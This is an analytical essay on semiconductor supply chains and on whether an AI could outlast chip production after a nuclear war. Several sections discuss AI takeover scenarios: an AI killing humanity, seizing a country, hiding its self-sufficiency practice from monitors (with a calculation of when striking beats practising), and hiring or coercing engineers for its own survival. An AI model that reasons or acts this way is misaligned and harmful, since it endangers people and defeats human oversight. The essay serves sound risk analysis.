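# Rebuilding leading-edge semiconductor manufacturing after a global nuclear war

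## How leading-edge chips are made, and three cases of war damage

An advanced computer chip is a piece of silicon, at most about the size of a large postage stamp, that carries billions of transistors, the microscopic switches a computer uses to calculate. Leading-edge chips are those made with the newest generations of manufacturing process in volume production. They include the processors that run today's large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Only a handful of companies operate factories, or fabs, that can make leading-edge chips. Those fabs depend on machines and materials from several other countries, and one type of machine has only one supplier in the world.

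A global nuclear war could break this arrangement in many places at once. How long would the survivors take to make leading-edge chips again? Could an AI that runs on such chips keep running on existing ones until then? The second answer depends on the first, because the longer production stops, the longer the existing chips have to last.

### From quartz to data centre

The raw material of an AI processor is quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. Refiners heat it with carbon to drive off the oxygen, convert the crude silicon into a volatile compound, distil that compound to remove impurities, and turn it back into solid silicon. The result is polysilicon, ultra-pure silicon made up of many small crystals (SFA Oxford). A chip needs one continuous crystal, so crystal growers melt the polysilicon and slowly pull out a single crystal in the shape of a long cylinder. They saw the cylinder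 into discs, called wafers, and polish them. Leading-edge fabs use wafers 300 millimetres across.

In the fab, machines build transistors and wiring on the wafer layer by layer. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, an analysis of a database of the world's fabs, describes this stage as the deposition, patterning and etching of materials. Typically, one machine deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects the layer's pattern onto the resist, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) for the finest layers. Coarser layers can be made with an older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine. A developing fluid washes away part of the resist, an etching machine removes the film that the resist no longer covers, and cleaning baths remove the leftover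 resist and stray particles. The process then repeats for the next layer.

Other operations come in between. Machines shoot boron or phosphorus atoms into the silicon to set its electrical properties, then heat the wafer briefly to repair the damage to the crystal. Polishing machines flatten the surface again so that the next pattern will be in focus, and inspection machines look for defects. An advanced logic chip (one that computes rather than stores data) takes more than 1,000 process steps, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from Averroes, a vendor of inspection software.

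This process takes months. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes a very large fab that has about 250,000 wafers in progress and starts and finishes some 100,000 each month, so a wafer spends an average of two and a half months in the fab, or about eleven weeks. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says fabrication takes from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on the complexity of the process, and that final assembly and test can add four to eight weeks. Even on the lower figures, a fab that started fresh wafers on the first day of a recovery, with every machine working, would have no finished processors for about four months.

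After the last layer of wiring, testers touch each chip on the wafer with fine probes to find the ones that work. Saws cut the wafer apart, and the good chips go on to packaging. This once meant little more than adding a protective case with metal contacts, but for AI processors it has become a demanding stage of its own. An AI processor has to read data very quickly, so it needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right next to it. Other companies make that memory in separate fabs by a different process, and most of it comes from two Korean firms, according to *The Geography of Compute*, a blog essay by rootnodes. A country with a fully working logic fab but no source of HBM could not make the AI processors of 2026. Packaging plants mount the processor and memory stacks on one base and test the finished package. Assemblers then solder the package to a circuit board and install the board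 in a server, which is shipped to a data centre.

### Who does each stage, and where

The company that designs a chip is often not the one that makes it. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, has never owned a fab. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips under contract, and by far the largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). For the map of the industry a convenient source is Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, a survey by Taiwan's representative in Singapore. He has an obvious interest in presenting Taiwan as indispensable, though most of his market shares come from outside research firms. His figures, with one addition on memory, give this picture:

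| Stage | Main firms | Home of the firms | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers | Japan, Taiwan | A small number of firms control supply |
| High-end photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Japan | About three-quarters of the market; close to all of it for EUV |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Sole supplier |
| Deposition, etching and inspection machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan | 41% (the three US firms) and 12% of the top 20 toolmakers' sales, 2024 |
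| Advanced logic chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | 69%, 21% and 10% of the three firms' combined capacity, end of 2025 (forecast) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Mostly the two Korean firms, by rootnodes' account |
| Contract packaging and testing | ASE, Amkor, JCET | Taiwan, United States, China | Taiwanese firms take 54% of the top ten's revenue, 2024 |

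How dominant TSMC looks depends on the measure. Most headlines use its share of foundry revenue. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports an estimate by the market researcher TrendForce, and Counterpoint Research's *Global semiconductor foundry market share* gives a separate estimate of 73% for the first quarter of 2026. Both cover contract work on old and new processes, and exclude the processors that Intel makes for its own products. The 69% in the table measures capacity, but TrendForce's definition of "advanced" there includes processes that are a decade old. The OECD finds that fabs in Taiwan can start 1.55 million wafers of advanced logic a month, those in the United States 0.84 million and those in China 0.39 million, all converted to 8-inch wafers, which are smaller than the ones these fabs use. Its definition of advanced is also broad, and according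 to an OECD annex, commercial data tend to overstate how much a fab makes at its finest process.

Production of the chips that matter to AI is even more concentrated than these figures show. Tung reports that AI processors were moving from 4-nanometre to 3-nanometre processes between late 2025 and 2026, and that TSMC was for the time being effectively the only supplier at 3 nanometres. More than 90% of TSMC's capacity was in Taiwan at the end of 2025. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that advanced processes for AI were still in short supply in spring 2026.

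Some leading-edge chips are made outside Taiwan. TSMC's first fab in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and the company plans 3-nanometre production there for the second half of 2027. Intel also makes its newest processors in Arizona. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. Losing Taiwan alone would therefore be disastrous for supply, but other manufacturers would still be able to make leading-edge chips, as would TSMC in Arizona.

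The supply chain is less reassuring further up, because the fabs in Arizona and South Korea buy from the same toolmakers and chemical firms as the fabs in Taiwan. ASML assembles its EUV machines in one Dutch town, Veldhoven, and makes around forty a year, according to a second-hand figure from rootnodes. The think tank interface finds that no region has the entire production chain on its own territory. EconPol's *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* uses trade data to show that nine core countries dominate trade in the materials and equipment. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) reports, from a briefing, that an average chip directly involves 25 countries. The two figures are compatible, because many of the 25 probably do work that another country could take over, while several of the nine supply things that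 no other country can.

### Nodes, yield and the missing input

Engineers call each named generation of manufacturing process a node, as in the "3-nanometre node". The number once tracked the size of features on the chip, but the OECD notes that it lost this meaning below about 14 or 16 nanometres, where names came to depend partly on marketing. A smaller number still generally means more transistors in the same area, and it usually means harder manufacturing. The OECD also treats EUV machines as a requirement for nodes of 5 nanometres and below. Using EUV at these nodes is normal practice but may not be strictly necessary, since Tung reports that the Chinese foundry SMIC, which has no access to EUV, was aiming to mass-produce a 5-nanometre process with DUV machines alone, at higher cost and lower yield.

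Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Production takes more than 1,000 steps, so tiny losses at each step compound. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, about 37% of the chips would survive (0.999^1,000). If each step ruined one in ten thousand, about 90% would survive. A speaker in National Chengchi University's *IDAS Series* said that leading-edge production works to near-atomic tolerances, where small defects, contamination or misalignment can sharply cut yield.

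Defects reduce yield most for large chips, and AI processors are among the largest chips made. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall on the wafer at random and one defect ruins a chip, so the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the chip and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. If D is 0.1 per square centimetre, a figure chosen for illustration, a chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 90%, and one of eight square centimetres, about the size of a big AI processor, has a yield of 45%. If a fab restarted with dirtier air and poorer chemicals and D rose to 0.5, the small chip's yield would fall to 61% and the large chip's to below 2%. Real losses would be milder, since designers build in spare circuits so that a partly faulty chip can still be sold, but a damaged industry could plausibly make small chips again well before AI processors.

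A company can also own every necessary machine and still struggle with yield. Samsung has decades of experience and access to suppliers worldwide, yet Counterpoint Research says the company's main target in 2026 is raising the yield of its 2-nanometre process.

A fab may also lack an input entirely. Every wafer has to pass through the full sequence, and extra silicon cannot make up for missing photoresist. When any one input runs out, the line stops, however much of the others is in stock, and the wafers in progress stay unfinished. A rough calculation shows the risk for a long supply chain. Suppose a chip needed goods or services from 25 countries, none could substitute for another, and each had a 90% chance of still delivering after a war. The chance that all 25 would deliver is then 0.9 to the 25th power, or about 7%. Substitutes would improve those odds, but a single cause, such as a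 halt to shipping, could stop many suppliers at once, and 90% per country is optimistic for the aftermath of a nuclear war.

Other fabs could do little to replace those that make leading-edge chips. Of the 810 production fabs whose products the OECD could classify, 48 can make advanced logic, and 96% of those make nothing else. The OECD concludes that a fab set up for power or analog chips cannot make logic or memory, and that different process technologies are not interchangeable even at the same node. A surviving factory for car chips would therefore be useful, but not for making leading-edge chips.

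### Three cases of damage and three grades of recovery

How much of this industry would survive a nuclear war depends on the combatants' choices, which nobody can know in advance. Three assumed outcomes make the problem manageable. Each specifies what remains after the war, without predicting which fabs or cities an attacker would hit.

In the *cut-off case*, many fabs still stand, but trade and supply have stopped. A fab in Arizona may have its machines, staff and electricity but receive no photoresist from Japan and no spare parts from the Netherlands. It can run only until the first essential supply runs out. The difficulty is more economic and political than technical, because most of what the fab lacks may still exist somewhere.

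In the *destroyed case*, the main fabs and the toolmakers, including ASML, are gone, but several billion people survive. They would still have textbooks, older factories and many engineers.

In the *unstaffed case*, the equipment survives, but the people who ran it are dead or cannot get to the plant. This may be among the worst outcomes for production, because a leading-edge plant relies on what rootnodes calls the tacit knowledge of tens of thousands of engineers, meaning skill that they have never written down and usually pass on by working together.

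Recovery likewise comes in three grades. *Restarting* means running surviving fabs again, which could in principle yield chips within months of the last missing delivery. *Rebuilding* means building new fabs with tools that survive or that somebody still knows how to make. This takes years even in peacetime. By Tung's dates, TSMC's first Arizona fab needed from 2022 to late 2024 just to get from the first installation of equipment to volume production, with an experienced owner and every supplier in business. *Re-creating* means making the tools themselves anew, along with whatever those tools need. It has no close precedent, because no country has ever had to reproduce the modern toolmaking industry from what was left of it.

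A single case can lead to more than one grade. Cut-off fabs might restart within a year if shipping resumed, or decay until they needed rebuilding. In the destroyed case, the most advanced tools would need re-creation, but older ones perhaps only rebuilding. A real war could also mix the cases, with Taiwan's fabs destroyed, Arizona's cut off and others without staff. If Veldhoven were gone, an intact fab in Arizona might restart and run for some time, but once its EUV machines failed, it would be in the same position as the places that had lost everything.

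The question about AI depends on three further assumptions: that some data centres survive the war with working processors, that shielding or distance has protected their electronics, and that they have power. If any of these is false, the AI stops at once, however soon anyone could make new chips.

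## The view that a compute-dependent AI would not outlast the chip industry

One view is that an AI would stop running not long after people stopped making chips. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argued for this view in a 2023 blog post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society.) The post replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead" within the same second. AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict, because if everyone fell over dead tomorrow, the AI would lose the people who keep it running.

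### The argument step by step

1. An AI runs on processors, and processors need electricity. People operate the power plants, fix what breaks in the grid and make the spare parts.
2. Processors wear out. AI Impacts gives a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models, a life of about five to seven years.
3. Replacements come from a supply chain with only a few key firms at each step, in different parts of the world. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which other organisations have found hard to copy.
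4. An AI that has never done this work cannot be confident that it could. By killing the people who do it, the AI would bet its future on untested skills.
5. An AI with long-term goals has to survive in order to pursue them, so it would avoid such a bet.

The argument has two conclusions. The first is physical, that an AI without people would eventually stop running. The second is about motive, that a far-sighted AI would foresee this and leave people alive. The physical conclusion could be true even of an AI too reckless or ill-informed to act on it. It is also the one relevant to a nuclear war, because processors wear out no matter who started the war.

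In the AI Impacts scenario, it hardly matters whether processors last five to seven years or thirty. If nobody is alive to make chips and the AI cannot make them, failed processors are never replaced, and a longer lifespan only delays when the AI stops running.

### Small shocks with large effects

Past disruptions support the claim that chip production depends on a great many things going right, though they were tiny compared with a war. The essayist Gwern collected several in *Slowing Moore's Law*, written around 2012 and extended later. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Gwern was examining whether governments could delay some forms of AI, chiefly computer emulations of the human brain, by regulating fabs. He thinks this is feasible in principle because a small number of fabs draw on a vast range of skills, tools and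 materials and supply chips to every other industry.

In December 2010 the voltage supplying a Toshiba-SanDisk memory fab dipped for about 0.07 seconds. The fab took two days to return to full operation, and an analyst put the loss at a fifth of its output for the quarter, or 7.5% of world production. A 13-minute power cut at a Toshiba fab in June 2019 reduced the world's flash memory output that quarter by an estimated 16%. In July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan removed most of the world's supply of a resin used in packaging memory chips (Gwern quotes one report that gives the share as 60% and another that gives it as more than 90%). The average spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks.

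Gwern's longest example is hard drives, which come from an industry that is concentrated like chipmaking. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit an area that made about a quarter of the world's drives. Shipments did not recover until September 2012. Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk, did not get back to its pre-flood cost per gigabyte until September 2013. Cost per gigabyte had been falling steeply for decades before the floods. Gwern estimates that the flooding set this trend back by two years, although he also thinks that mergers among drive makers had weakened competition.

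This is good evidence that small faults do large damage, but weaker evidence that the damage would last. The Toshiba fab was back at full operation in two days. After the 1993 explosion, the industry found plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week, and speculators and an existing shortage caused much of the price rise. Every affected company could also turn to undamaged suppliers and toolmakers. Gwern himself expects that terrorist attacks on the fabs of one country and its neighbours would delay progress by years rather than decades, because firms would rebuild elsewhere and expand the fabs they still had. A global nuclear war might leave firms no undamaged place to do this.

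Gwern points out that Moore's law has held during an unusually peaceful period, without a major war in the countries it depends on. It has never had to survive a "multilateral thermonuclear exchange," so it lacks that evidence of robustness. If every fab were gone but research went on, he argues, people could make chips only by hand in small quantities, and each advance would make a batch more expensive. Rebuilding on an industrial scale would require enormous investment. Gwern cites a projected cost of more than $26 billion for one TSMC fab planned for 2015, which is comparable to the Manhattan Project's cost of $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars.

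He also points out that several countries built the bomb once they knew it was possible, but that their weapons were mostly crude compared with the best American and Russian designs. If chips follow the same pattern, that is another reason, besides yield, to expect simple chips to return well before AI processors.

### Could the AI replace the experts, or keep them?

AI Impacts anticipates the objection that a very capable AI could work out chip-making by itself, and replies that it might, but could be confident only after trying. Robots with hands as good as human ones would reduce the risk dramatically, but the AI would still have to learn the particular skills, as people do.

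*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives an idea of how much there would be to learn. It lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself physically, including those for maintaining chip factories, supplying spare parts and acquiring raw materials. Yamakawa concludes that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century with the technology of the time, but much less with well-chosen human help. The list is more useful than the century estimate, which deserves little weight because Yamakawa asked language models to rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 to 5, on a scale that already defined a 5 as a problem that may take over a century.

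An AI could also practise first, while people were still around. AI Impacts answers that people would notice. They may find it hard to tell whether a clever AI is deceiving them about its aims, but they can much more easily see it making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid.

This answer weakens the last step of the argument. Let p be the chance that an AI could sustain itself untested after killing everyone, and q the chance that people would catch and stop it while it practised. On the generous assumption that undetected practice guarantees success, practising succeeds with probability 1 − q, and striking at once succeeds with probability p. If p is 20% and q is 30%, practising is better, at 70% against 20%. If close monitoring raises q to 90%, practising succeeds only 10% of the time, and striking at once is better. The AI could also do nothing suspicious and wait for people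 to automate the chip industry for their own reasons. That would be better than both options, but an AI that expected its developers to replace it next month would not have time to wait. The argument about motive is therefore strongest for an AI with plenty of time.

An AI might try to force or persuade the experts to carry on. AI Impacts considers this possible but difficult, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live in many countries and may not share an ideology. By contrast, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The comparison is loose, because the German army had already invaded and a surrender is easier to extract than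 years of precise work.

The group's other suggestion, that an AI could steal money and hire people, is a stronger objection to the AI Impacts reply. Fab engineers do not have to agree with whoever pays them, or even know who it is. As long as the economy works, an AI could keep chips in production with very little persuasion. But it would then be keeping the experts alive, which is what AI Impacts said a prudent AI would do.

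### An AI indifferent to its own survival

One objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that the scenario assumes an AI with long-term goals, which would drive it to gather resources and power because these help with almost any long-term aim (instrumental convergence). An AI without such goals would have less reason to spare people to ensure its own survival, but also less reason to kill them. AI Impacts acknowledges that this argument is not conclusive, since some people do kill others and then themselves.

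An AI could, for ordinary reasons, act in a way that cut off its own chip supply. It might have a short-term goal that it could finish on the hardware it already had. Someone might have given it the goal of causing destruction. Or it might not realize how much it depended on people until spare parts stopped arriving. The prospect of losing their chip supply would not deter any of these AIs, though the loss would still limit how long they ran.

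That limit could decide how much harm such an AI did. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes studying with an engineer and a mathematician how an AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that it would need four things: the objective, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Even an AI with no wish to outlive its victims would need the last of these, because society would collapse before everyone was dead and the AI would have to take further action against the survivors.

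RAND researchers judged that once enough people had died, the infrastructure on which AI currently depends "would almost certainly shut down", according to a passage of their report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Their scenario was a pandemic in which an AI spread a disease by drone, and they were considering the infrastructure of 2025, so the judgement does not transfer directly to a nuclear war or to a more automated economy. It does suggest that power and maintenance could fail long before the processors wore out.

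### The remedies the argument overlooks

A commenter on the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI seeking power would need people for more than zero days, but called this obvious and said the interesting question is how many days. The commenter thought the author had never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so had missed "obvious partial mitigations" and overstated the difficulties.

The comment gives no examples, but an AI could stockpile processors and spare parts, run fewer machines at a time, strip failed servers for components, or keep a small workforce alive. These measures would not produce new chips, but they would keep the AI running for longer, and it could use that time to learn. It would also be odd for an AI able to kill eight billion people in one second not to have considered its power supply. The criticism is fair, because AI Impacts shows that an AI of the present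 kind would depend on people but does not show for how long.

### When the disaster is a nuclear war

AI Impacts imagines a world with no people and undamaged factories. A nuclear war would probably leave many people alive and destroy some of the factories. Vermeer and his colleagues judge that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-odd warheads, some people would most likely survive, because humans are too numerous and too spread out. The three cases of war damage differ from the AI Impacts scenario as follows:

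| Situation | People with the skills | Factories | What new AI processors would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies at once (AI Impacts) | None | Intact | An AI that can do all the work itself |
| Unstaffed case | Dead or out of reach | Intact | Robots, or survivors who learn the work again |
| Cut-off case | Many | Many intact | Trade and supplies |
| Destroyed case | Some, among several billion survivors | Main fabs and toolmakers gone | New fabs and new tools |

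The unstaffed case is closest to the original argument, but even there the AI would have survivors to recruit and train. In the destroyed case, the AI would be worse off in one respect than if everyone had died but the machines had survived, because capable robots could at least try to run an intact fab.

The argument about motive also depends on who starts the war. If governments start it, the AI has not chosen to take the risk, and its preferences do not prevent the damage. If an AI planned the war to get rid of people, it would have chosen a poor method, because the war could wreck the fabs it needed and leave a great many people alive with reason to switch it off.

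If some people survive the war, the lifetime of the remaining processors becomes decisive, because they must keep the AI running until somebody makes suitable replacements. Their lifetime hardly matters in the AI Impacts scenario, where everyone is dead and no replacements will ever be made unless the AI can make them itself. Survivors may eventually be able to make them. If the processors could keep the AI running for seven years, it would outlast a restart of chip production that took two years but not a re-creation of lost tools that took twenty. The AI would also need the survivors to let it have some of the new chips, which they might want for power stations, hospitals and telephones.

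## The view that surviving chips would buy enough time

Gwern, who collected the evidence of how easily chip production breaks down, does not think a breakdown would soon stop an AI. He explained why in a 2024 online exchange with Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher. Even if fabs are fragile, the chips they have already shipped may keep working for decades, and an AI with enough of those chips might not need a fab for a very long time.

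### Gwern's exchange with Jurkovic

Like AI Impacts, Jurkovic thought that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because the power would fail soon afterwards. To take over for good, it would need a way to maintain and expand its infrastructure, using people, robots or something more exotic. He therefore expected an AI to take over only after hundreds of thousands of robots as capable as people were working in factories, unless it had invented microscopic machines that could do the same work.

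Gwern replied that the power would last longer than Jurkovic assumed. Solar panels need no operators, and nuclear and hydroelectric plants can run by themselves for weeks or months. AIs that controlled the grid's computers could shut most of it down in an orderly way, and they could have stored energy or built their own power plants in advance. They would need only one working site to start from. Gwern did not think an AI would prefer this plan, but he thought it was an option. Jurkovic said he had been thinking of days or weeks, and accepted that months were plausible.

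Jurkovic and Gwern disagreed more about what would happen next. Jurkovic imagined being uploaded into a computer, with everyone else dead and any ten thousand of the world's robots under his control. He thought it would still be hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs. Gwern asked why so many robots would all break beyond repair within a few years. He also thought "eventually" could mean centuries, because the AI would inherit the world's processors. As he understood it, semiconductors have a working half-life of several decades, particularly when unused. A century later there would probably still be billions of working processors, perhaps after mild repair. The new ones in warehouses and in transit would alone number in the millions. People got from the first transistor to today's chips in less than a century, and the AI would have the advantage of coming second.

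Gwern gives no source for the half-life. If it were 30 years, about a tenth of the chips would still work after a century, so having billions of working chips then would require tens of billions at the start. That number is plausible only if it includes the simple processors in phones, cars and appliances. AI processors are a very small part of that total.

Jurkovic's position is also milder than his thought experiment suggests. He expected a capable AI to avoid this situation by first setting up a base, which he thought would need at least a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. He considered this hard to do within a year, for lack of good robots, but not very hard later. He gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2027 a robot would pass the "coffee test" by walking into an unfamiliar home and making coffee. So the two largely agree about an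 AI that has prepared, but disagree about one caught unprepared, which could easily happen in a nuclear war started by people.

### A year to build robots and fabs

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, considers whether an AI could kill everyone without superintelligence or nanotechnology, both of which many people find improbable. The AI would first take power in one country, perhaps through a human puppet or a staged coup. It would then fill the country with robots that build more robots and operate machinery designed for people. Finally, it would attack everyone else with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. The post calls chip fabs the main difficulty in the building stage and suggests that the work may take around a year.

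The AI spends that year in an undamaged country, with a government's powers and a living workforce, before the nuclear attack, so the figure is not an estimate of how long recovery from a nuclear war would take. The post gives no calculation for it, and it looks far too short. Even TSMC needed roughly twice as long to equip its first Arizona fab and bring it into volume production. The robots would also have to multiply very quickly, because the post says that the robotic infrastructure must grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy. If that meant a billion robots and the AI started with a thousand, their number would have to double about twenty times, or once every 18 days.

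One reader of the post considered a much poorer starting point, suggesting that if a virus killed most people, a clever AI might manage with a single robot, a roomful of equipment and a roof covered in solar panels. It could scavenge parts until it could build something better. Another reader replied that the robot and the panels would wear out long before the AI could make new chips or panels. The robot might build a second one from old car parts, but this reader suspected that each copy would be less reliable and less dexterous than the last, and that the work would wear down the original.

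Much of this dispute is about how many working robots an average robot adds before it fails. If the AI starts with ten thousand robots and each adds an average of 1.2, there are about 62,000 after ten generations. If each adds only 0.8, about 1,100 remain. Starting with more robots gives the AI more time to improve its methods, but doesn't by itself make a shrinking population grow. There is good reason to expect a higher number because robots could repair each other, as a commenter in a separate discussion pointed out, but the need for fingers, motors and sensors as good as the factory-made originals is a reason to expect a lower one.

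One commenter observed that Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, damaged its own ability to build robots by starting a nuclear war too early, because such a war would destroy most chip production.

### Whether the chips would survive

The argument that surviving chips would buy enough time combines three separate claims. The first is that the chips would *survive*, meaning they would still work if someone supplied them with power. The second is that an AI could keep *operating* on them. The third is that the AI could *grow*, meaning it could increase its computing power, at first by collecting more chips and eventually by making them.

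The claim that chips would survive is the best supported part of this view. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years, while Gwern estimates several decades for semiconductors, but these figures may partly measure different things. According to AFP (2025), cloud computing companies typically assumed before the AI boom that their chips and servers would last about six years, and current doubts about that assumption concern how soon chips become obsolete. A company may retire a working chip because a newer one does the same job for less money.

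Rental prices show this effect. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a note from a university centre for technology policy, reports that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia AI processor, fell by 70% from its peak of more than $8 an hour. Rents for the H100 and the older A100 had dropped to little more than the cost of running them, and one index rated Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as roughly 25 times more efficient. After a war that stopped chip production, no newer models would make the H100 obsolete. Its high electricity use would still be a drawback, but an AI with no alternative would have little reason to discard it.

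Gwern's scenario leaves all of these chips in place, but a nuclear war would destroy some of them, although it might spare a much larger share of the chips than of the fabs. Leading-edge production is concentrated in Taiwan, while the finished processors go to data centres, offices and homes around the world, so an attack that ended production could leave much of the existing stock intact. The new chips that Gwern counts on would be less safe, because many are in packaging plants and warehouses in the same region as the fabs. The largest AI data centres also hold many processors each, so the loss of a few sites could remove a large share of the best ones.

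### Whether an AI could keep operating them

A processor depends on the rest of its server, including memory, circuit boards, power supplies and usually fans or pumps, any of which may fail first. Suppose each server needs five parts, and 80% of each kind still work after some years. If nobody touches the servers, only about a third (0.8^5) will have all five parts working. If someone can move good parts between servers of the same type, up to 80% of the servers can run. Scavenging would thus more than double the number of working servers, but it depends on someone still being able to swap the parts years later.

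Electricity matters even sooner. In another discussion of the same scenario, a sceptic insisted that an AI would run out of power within two weeks of everyone's death. When told that the imagined AI ran on its own solar panels, the sceptic accepted that it could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly, so their disagreement had been mostly about the grid. The question here assumes that some data centres have power after the war, which sets that objection aside, but each extra site the AI used would need its own supply.

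An AI might also try to use the many processors outside data centres. Fortune (2025) cites a note from Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, on "distributed AI", which links unused chips in places such as homes, offices and universities into one virtual network. Such a network can be slower than a cluster in a single building, but can keep working better when some of its computers fail. That would help in a war if the connections between the computers survived. If they did not, somebody would have to find the chips, carry them to one place and build machines around them, and the AI could use only the part of Gwern's planet of processors that had been collected.

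War would also prevent the preparation that Gwern's argument partly relies on. His AIs choose when to act, so they can store energy and plan an orderly shutdown of the grid. An AI that did not expect the war would have only the spare parts and robots that happened to be nearby.

On the other hand, the AI would probably have people to help it. Survivors could replace fans and repair power lines, and they might do it willingly if the AI gave them useful medical or engineering advice. But they might also want its electricity for themselves.

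### Whether an AI could grow on them

An AI could grow without any fab by adding existing chips until it had gathered all those it could reach. Its computing power would then decline as the chips failed. How many useful robots it could run would depend heavily on how much computing each one required. One commenter thought that the chips in a self-driving car would be about enough to run a robot. Others believe that human-level control would take something like 10,000 high-quality GPUs per robot. At that rate, a million surviving GPUs could run only a hundred robots, compared with a million robots if each needed one GPU.

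Better software would let the surviving chips do more. Another participant in Gwern's exchange guessed that software would improve so much that an AI would need few new chips until its technology was advanced enough to make better ones easily. If each improvement halved the computing needed for a given task, an AI that had lost 90% of its chips would be back to its old level after three or four improvements, and one that had lost 99% would need about seven. Someone who expects several of these within months has little reason to worry about losing most of the chips. But AI research runs on chips too, so the same loss would slow the improvements down. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also points out that some kinds of technology may not speed up until there is physical infrastructure for experiments. Chipmaking is very likely one of them, since engineers find out whether a change has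 helped by processing wafers.

Supporters of this view think the AI would have time for such experiments. In a reply to *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, one commenter suggested that the AI might have enough automated industry to spend years learning to repair and expand its equipment, or might find a much simpler way to make its hardware. The commenter also doubted that people have any knowledge a future AI could not recover, if it knew the knowledge had existed and could see and handle things at least as well as people can. Another commenter proposed electron-beam lithography, in which a beam of electrons draws the pattern directly. This is far too slow for a company to use in place of EUV, but the machines are simpler, and an AI with plenty of time could build many of them.

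The condition about seeing and handling things is demanding. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even a superintelligent AI with perfect simulations and the best possible learning algorithm could not make the robots of the time do every task that people do, because of hard limits in the hardware. Physical projects also tend to be slow. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* recalls seeing sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, even though the speaker knew of no major hardware breakthrough that they had still needed. This example is weaker evidence about an AI on its own, which would not need customers or investors.

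A nuclear war would most weaken the claim that the AI could grow. If everyone died suddenly, the AI would have every fab and EUV machine to practise on, and could ruin some while it learned. If the war left the fabs intact but unstaffed, the AI would keep much of that advantage. If the war destroyed them, the AI's own hardware would slowly fail while robots or survivors re-created the tools.

### The facts that would decide the matter

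Whether an AI would stop soon after chip production did, or could live off the existing stock until new chips arrived, depends mainly on these facts:

- How long processors last in storage and in careful use, and how soon the other parts of a server fail. Gwern's view needs decades from both, or a supply of parts that somebody can still make.
- How many AI processors the war leaves in places where the AI can power them or from which it can collect them. A large world total is little help if most of the chips are out of reach.
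- How much computing it takes to direct useful physical work. A requirement of thousands of GPUs per robot would favour AI Impacts.
- Whether the available robots can repair and replace themselves faster than they wear out, or whether enough survivors would do the work for them.
- How much the AI had prepared before the war, above all in spare parts, independent power and practice at repairs.
- How long it would take to make suitable chips again, and whether simpler chips or slower machines would be good enough. If the answer is many decades, the AI would need nearly everything else on this list to go its way.

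## The view that prior automation decides the outcome

Gwern and Jurkovic both thought that an AI could manage without people if it had prepared enough. A third view is that this preparation decides the outcome. If machines were already making chips without people before the war, the AI would not depend on its old chips for long. Otherwise, its future would depend on what happened to the people who still did some of the work.

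### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposes a definition of full independence in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Cotra describes a population of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after everyone had died.

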